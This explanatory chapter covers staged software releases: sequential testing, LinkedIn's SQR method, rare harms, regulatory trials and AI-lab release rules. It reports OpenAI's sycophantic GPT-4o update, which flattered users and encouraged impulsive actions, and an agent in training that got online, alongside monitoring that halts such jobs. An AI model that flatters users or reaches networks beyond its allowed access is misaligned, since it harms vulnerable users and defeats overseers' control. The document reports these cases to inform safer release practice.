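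A sequential test allows for repeated looks. Abraham Wald, a mathematician, developed the method in the 1940s. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the new version gets 3% of claims wrong, like the old one, or 6%. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after each checked claim. A wrong decision is twice as likely at the higher error rate, so it doubles the ratio. A right decision multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97. The insurer then follows these rules:

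- If the ratio reaches 20, withdraw the new version.
- If it falls to 1/100, give the new version a larger share.
- Otherwise, keep the share where it is and check more claims.

If the true error rate is 3%, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate is 6%, it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 1/100. These limits hold however often anyone checks the ratio, as with the bets used in monitoring.

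Fifteen errors in the first 250 claims would raise the ratio to just above 20, while 15 in the first 500 would lower it to below 1/100. On average, the test would end after roughly 270 claims for a version with a 6% error rate and after about 450 for one with a 3% rate. A fixed-size test with the same risks of a wrong decision would need about 770. The insurer must still choose the two rates carefully, because a version that gets 4% of claims wrong would pass about two times in three.

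### LinkedIn's method

LinkedIn built a sequential test into its release process. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) explains the method, whose name stands for speed, quality and risk. LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year, each comparing a new feature with the existing product. A typical feature reached all users in four steps of about six days each. Teams chose their own steps, and in 2015 they used over 300 different sequences.

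Xu and colleagues objected that teams waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%, although the two stages serve different purposes. Their method has four phases:

1. *Limit the risk.* Start with a small share, and increase it as soon as the risk looks tolerable. The available steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%.
2. *Measure the effect.* Stay at 50% for at least a week.
3. *Check the machinery.* If engineers worry about the load on their servers, pause briefly at a share such as 75%.
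4. *Learn about lasting effects.* If there is a clear reason, keep a small group on the old version for a month or more.

The comparison is most precise when 50% of users have the new feature, because the smaller group is then as large as possible. If *q* is the share of users with the feature, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This expression is about 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%, so one day at 50% provides roughly as much information as five days at 5%.

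Holding a release at a low share can do more damage than expanding it. Xu and colleagues give the example of a feature that cuts revenue by 1%. Running it at 10% for two weeks would cost as much as 1.4 days at full use, and the loss would still be too small to detect. Running it at 50% for two days would cost as much as one day at full use, and the loss would be detectable.

To decide when to increase the share, LinkedIn calculates a risk score:

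risk = size of the effect × share of users the feature can affect × share who receive it

Suppose a feature reduces messages by 4% among the people it affects, who are half of all users. When the feature is released to 10% of users, the risk is 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.2% of all messages. At 25%, it is 0.5%. If the manager responsible for messaging will tolerate a loss of 0.3%, the feature can go to 10% of users but not to 25%. The formula uses a minimum value for both the share of users affected and the share who receive the release, so a very harmful feature counts as risky even if it reaches almost nobody.

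LinkedIn's sequential test estimates each day whether the risk is below the limit. LinkedIn accepts up to a 20% chance of passing a feature that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of blocking a safe one. Xu and colleagues justify this by saying that LinkedIn can find bad features quickly. A mortgage lender can't do this, so it should probably reverse the two figures.

If the evidence is still unclear after seven days, LinkedIn's method assumes that the change has no effect and recommends releasing it to a larger share of users. This is sensible for the colour of a button, but it would be especially dangerous outside LinkedIn's setting. A lender using it would treat a lack of information about loan defaults as evidence of safety. LinkedIn also tracks more than 100 measures for most features and requires only 80% of them to pass, provided none clearly fails. A measure of harm to a small group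 could easily be among the undecided 20%.

Xu and colleagues tested the method by replaying 484 past experiments. It recommended moving 71% of the features to the 50% stage after a median of 12 days, about half the time the teams had taken. After one day at 5%, it would have increased the share for 58% of the features, and a full week of data reversed none of those recommendations. This overstates the agreement, because any case still unclear after a week counted as a recommendation to proceed. The replay also included only features that had spent at least a week at 50%, so it left out any that engineers had withdrawn earlier, which were probably among the worst.

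### Rare harms

Some faults are too rare for a small trial to find. Suppose the insurer's new version mishandles one claim in 10,000, perhaps by refusing an emergency flight home for a patient on a ventilator. At 5% use, it decides 3,500 claims in a week. The chance that the fault appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,500 ≈ 30%

A reviewer also has to recognise the error when it appears. If reviewers catch 60% of such errors, the chance of finding one during the week falls to about 19%. The insurer would need about 30,000 claims for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once, which would take 60 days at 5% use or three days at full use. A week with no serious errors is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one error in 1,200 claims, or eight errors a day at full use.

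The insurer can do better if it knows which rare cases to worry about. A type of claim that accounts for one in every 10,000 arrives about 365 times a year, so last year's records contain enough examples for a useful test. Engineers can also invent test cases, such as a claim with a foreign medical certificate and two conflicting dates. For rare faults that nobody has imagined, the insurer has to rely on limits that don't depend on recognising the fault, such as requiring a person to confirm every refusal of emergency care.

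### Early users and slow harms

The people in a short trial may differ from those who come later. Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment overrepresents heavy users, because they are the most likely to visit on any given day. Suppose the insurer's new version gets 1% of business travellers' claims wrong and 5% of holidaymakers'. In a February trial, business travellers submit 80% of the claims, so the measured error rate is 1.8%. Over the whole year they submit only 40%, and the rate is 3.4%. Random assignment does not correct this, because both versions receive February's mix of claims. The insurer could correct it by measuring each group's error rate separately and weighting the rates by the annual mix, if the trial includes enough claims from holidaymakers.

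Users also change their behaviour over time. A redesigned page may attract clicks just because it is new, an effect that can fade within weeks. Some harms take longer to appear. A two-week trial of AI prompts in colonoscopy could show that doctors found more growths with the prompts, but not whether they would later become worse at finding growths unaided.

Keeping some users on the old version helps to reveal slow effects, but the old version's extra errors cost money. If the new version halves the insurer's error rate to 1.5% and 5% of claims stay with the old one, the insurer makes 7.5 avoidable errors a day, which cost about €45,000 a month. Xu and colleagues found that many teams ran such comparisons for a long time and learned nothing from them. The insurer should therefore decide beforehand what it wants to find out, such as whether refused travellers cancel their policies at renewal.

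### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the usual tests had gone well. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, and it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what the company knew before the launch:

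| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Tests on prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It chose the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

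A larger A/B test might not have helped. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also used these ratings, so the same preference for flattery could have influenced both the training and the tests. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would have measured their approval more precisely but still not known whether the answers were good for them. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

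OpenAI started the general rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, the company changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode partly supports the view that wide use reveals faults that tests miss, since OpenAI recognised the problem within two days of full release. But the expert testers had noticed something before then. If OpenAI had paused the release at 5% of users so that experts could read a sample of conversations, it might have identified the fault before the other 95% received the new version.

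OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates. For some releases, it planned an extra trial with volunteers. Volunteers may be more willing than ordinary users to report a problem, but less likely to ask ChatGPT for advice during a personal crisis, when flattery can do the most harm.

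### Supervised trials and pre-approved changes

A regulator can take part in a staged release. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, runs AI Live Testing. Towers (2026), who heads a data science unit at the FCA, says it lets firms test AI services in "real-world conditions" with the regulator's support and oversight. A technical partner, Advai, helps the firms. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* lists three phases: discovery, validation of the framework, and testing and evaluation of the AI system.

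The FCA planned two groups of about five to ten firms each, with the first starting in October 2025. FX News Group's *FCA works with major firms to test AI safely* lists seven participants, including the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Such trials could help settle practical questions that general rules leave open. Nassr and Mueller (2026) report in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that many find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, or to choose thresholds for fairness.

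The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the scheme. According to the FCA's *FS25/5*, an evaluation is due in early 2027. Until then, there is little evidence on whether participants release safer systems than other firms. Firms apply to join, so participants may already be more careful than other firms.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes before a company makes them. Manufacturers normally need a new review before they significantly change a device, which is awkward for software that improves with new data. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. FDA guidance for AI software, which the agency finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts:

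- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

For example, the maker of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to catch at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test scans without raising more false alarms than before. A version that meets the agreed conditions can go to hospitals without another application. The plan does not cover a version that fails them, or a change that makes the software look for tumours as well.

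This saves time on changes the company can foresee, and the company can't lower the pass mark after a disappointing result. But flaws in the test also become permanent. If the test set contains no children's scans, every approved update could get worse at reading them and still pass. The insurer could adopt a similar plan without a regulator. Its engineers could add new airlines after a standard test, but they would need senior approval to change the model or policy rules.

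### Release rules at AI laboratories

The insurer's new version cannot harm a traveller until it decides live claims, but the most capable AI models can do damage before release. OpenAI found this in September 2026, when an agent in training got online. Employees also use new models to develop later ones, which a hidden fault could affect. AI companies have therefore begun to add checks before their staff can use a new model.

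In November 2026, OpenAI described separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. 日本時事新聞 reports that training takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. When staff start using a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and watches it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by large numbers of people.

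OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further by calling for structured safety documents before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally, these would be *safety cases*, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as a goal to work towards and acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity nobody has dealt with before.

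Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company describes the rule as an experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he opposes stopping altogether. He also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

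Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these waits would slow AI progress. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. He welcomes the 14-day rule partly as practice for longer waits.

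Two weeks is long enough to repeat a set of tests, but probably too short to reveal a rare fault or one that develops slowly. The wait makes research safer only if someone examines the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are worrying. OpenAI's reviews can in principle hold a model back until the evidence is adequate, but people then have to agree on what counts as adequate. Lifland thinks such disputes are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research.
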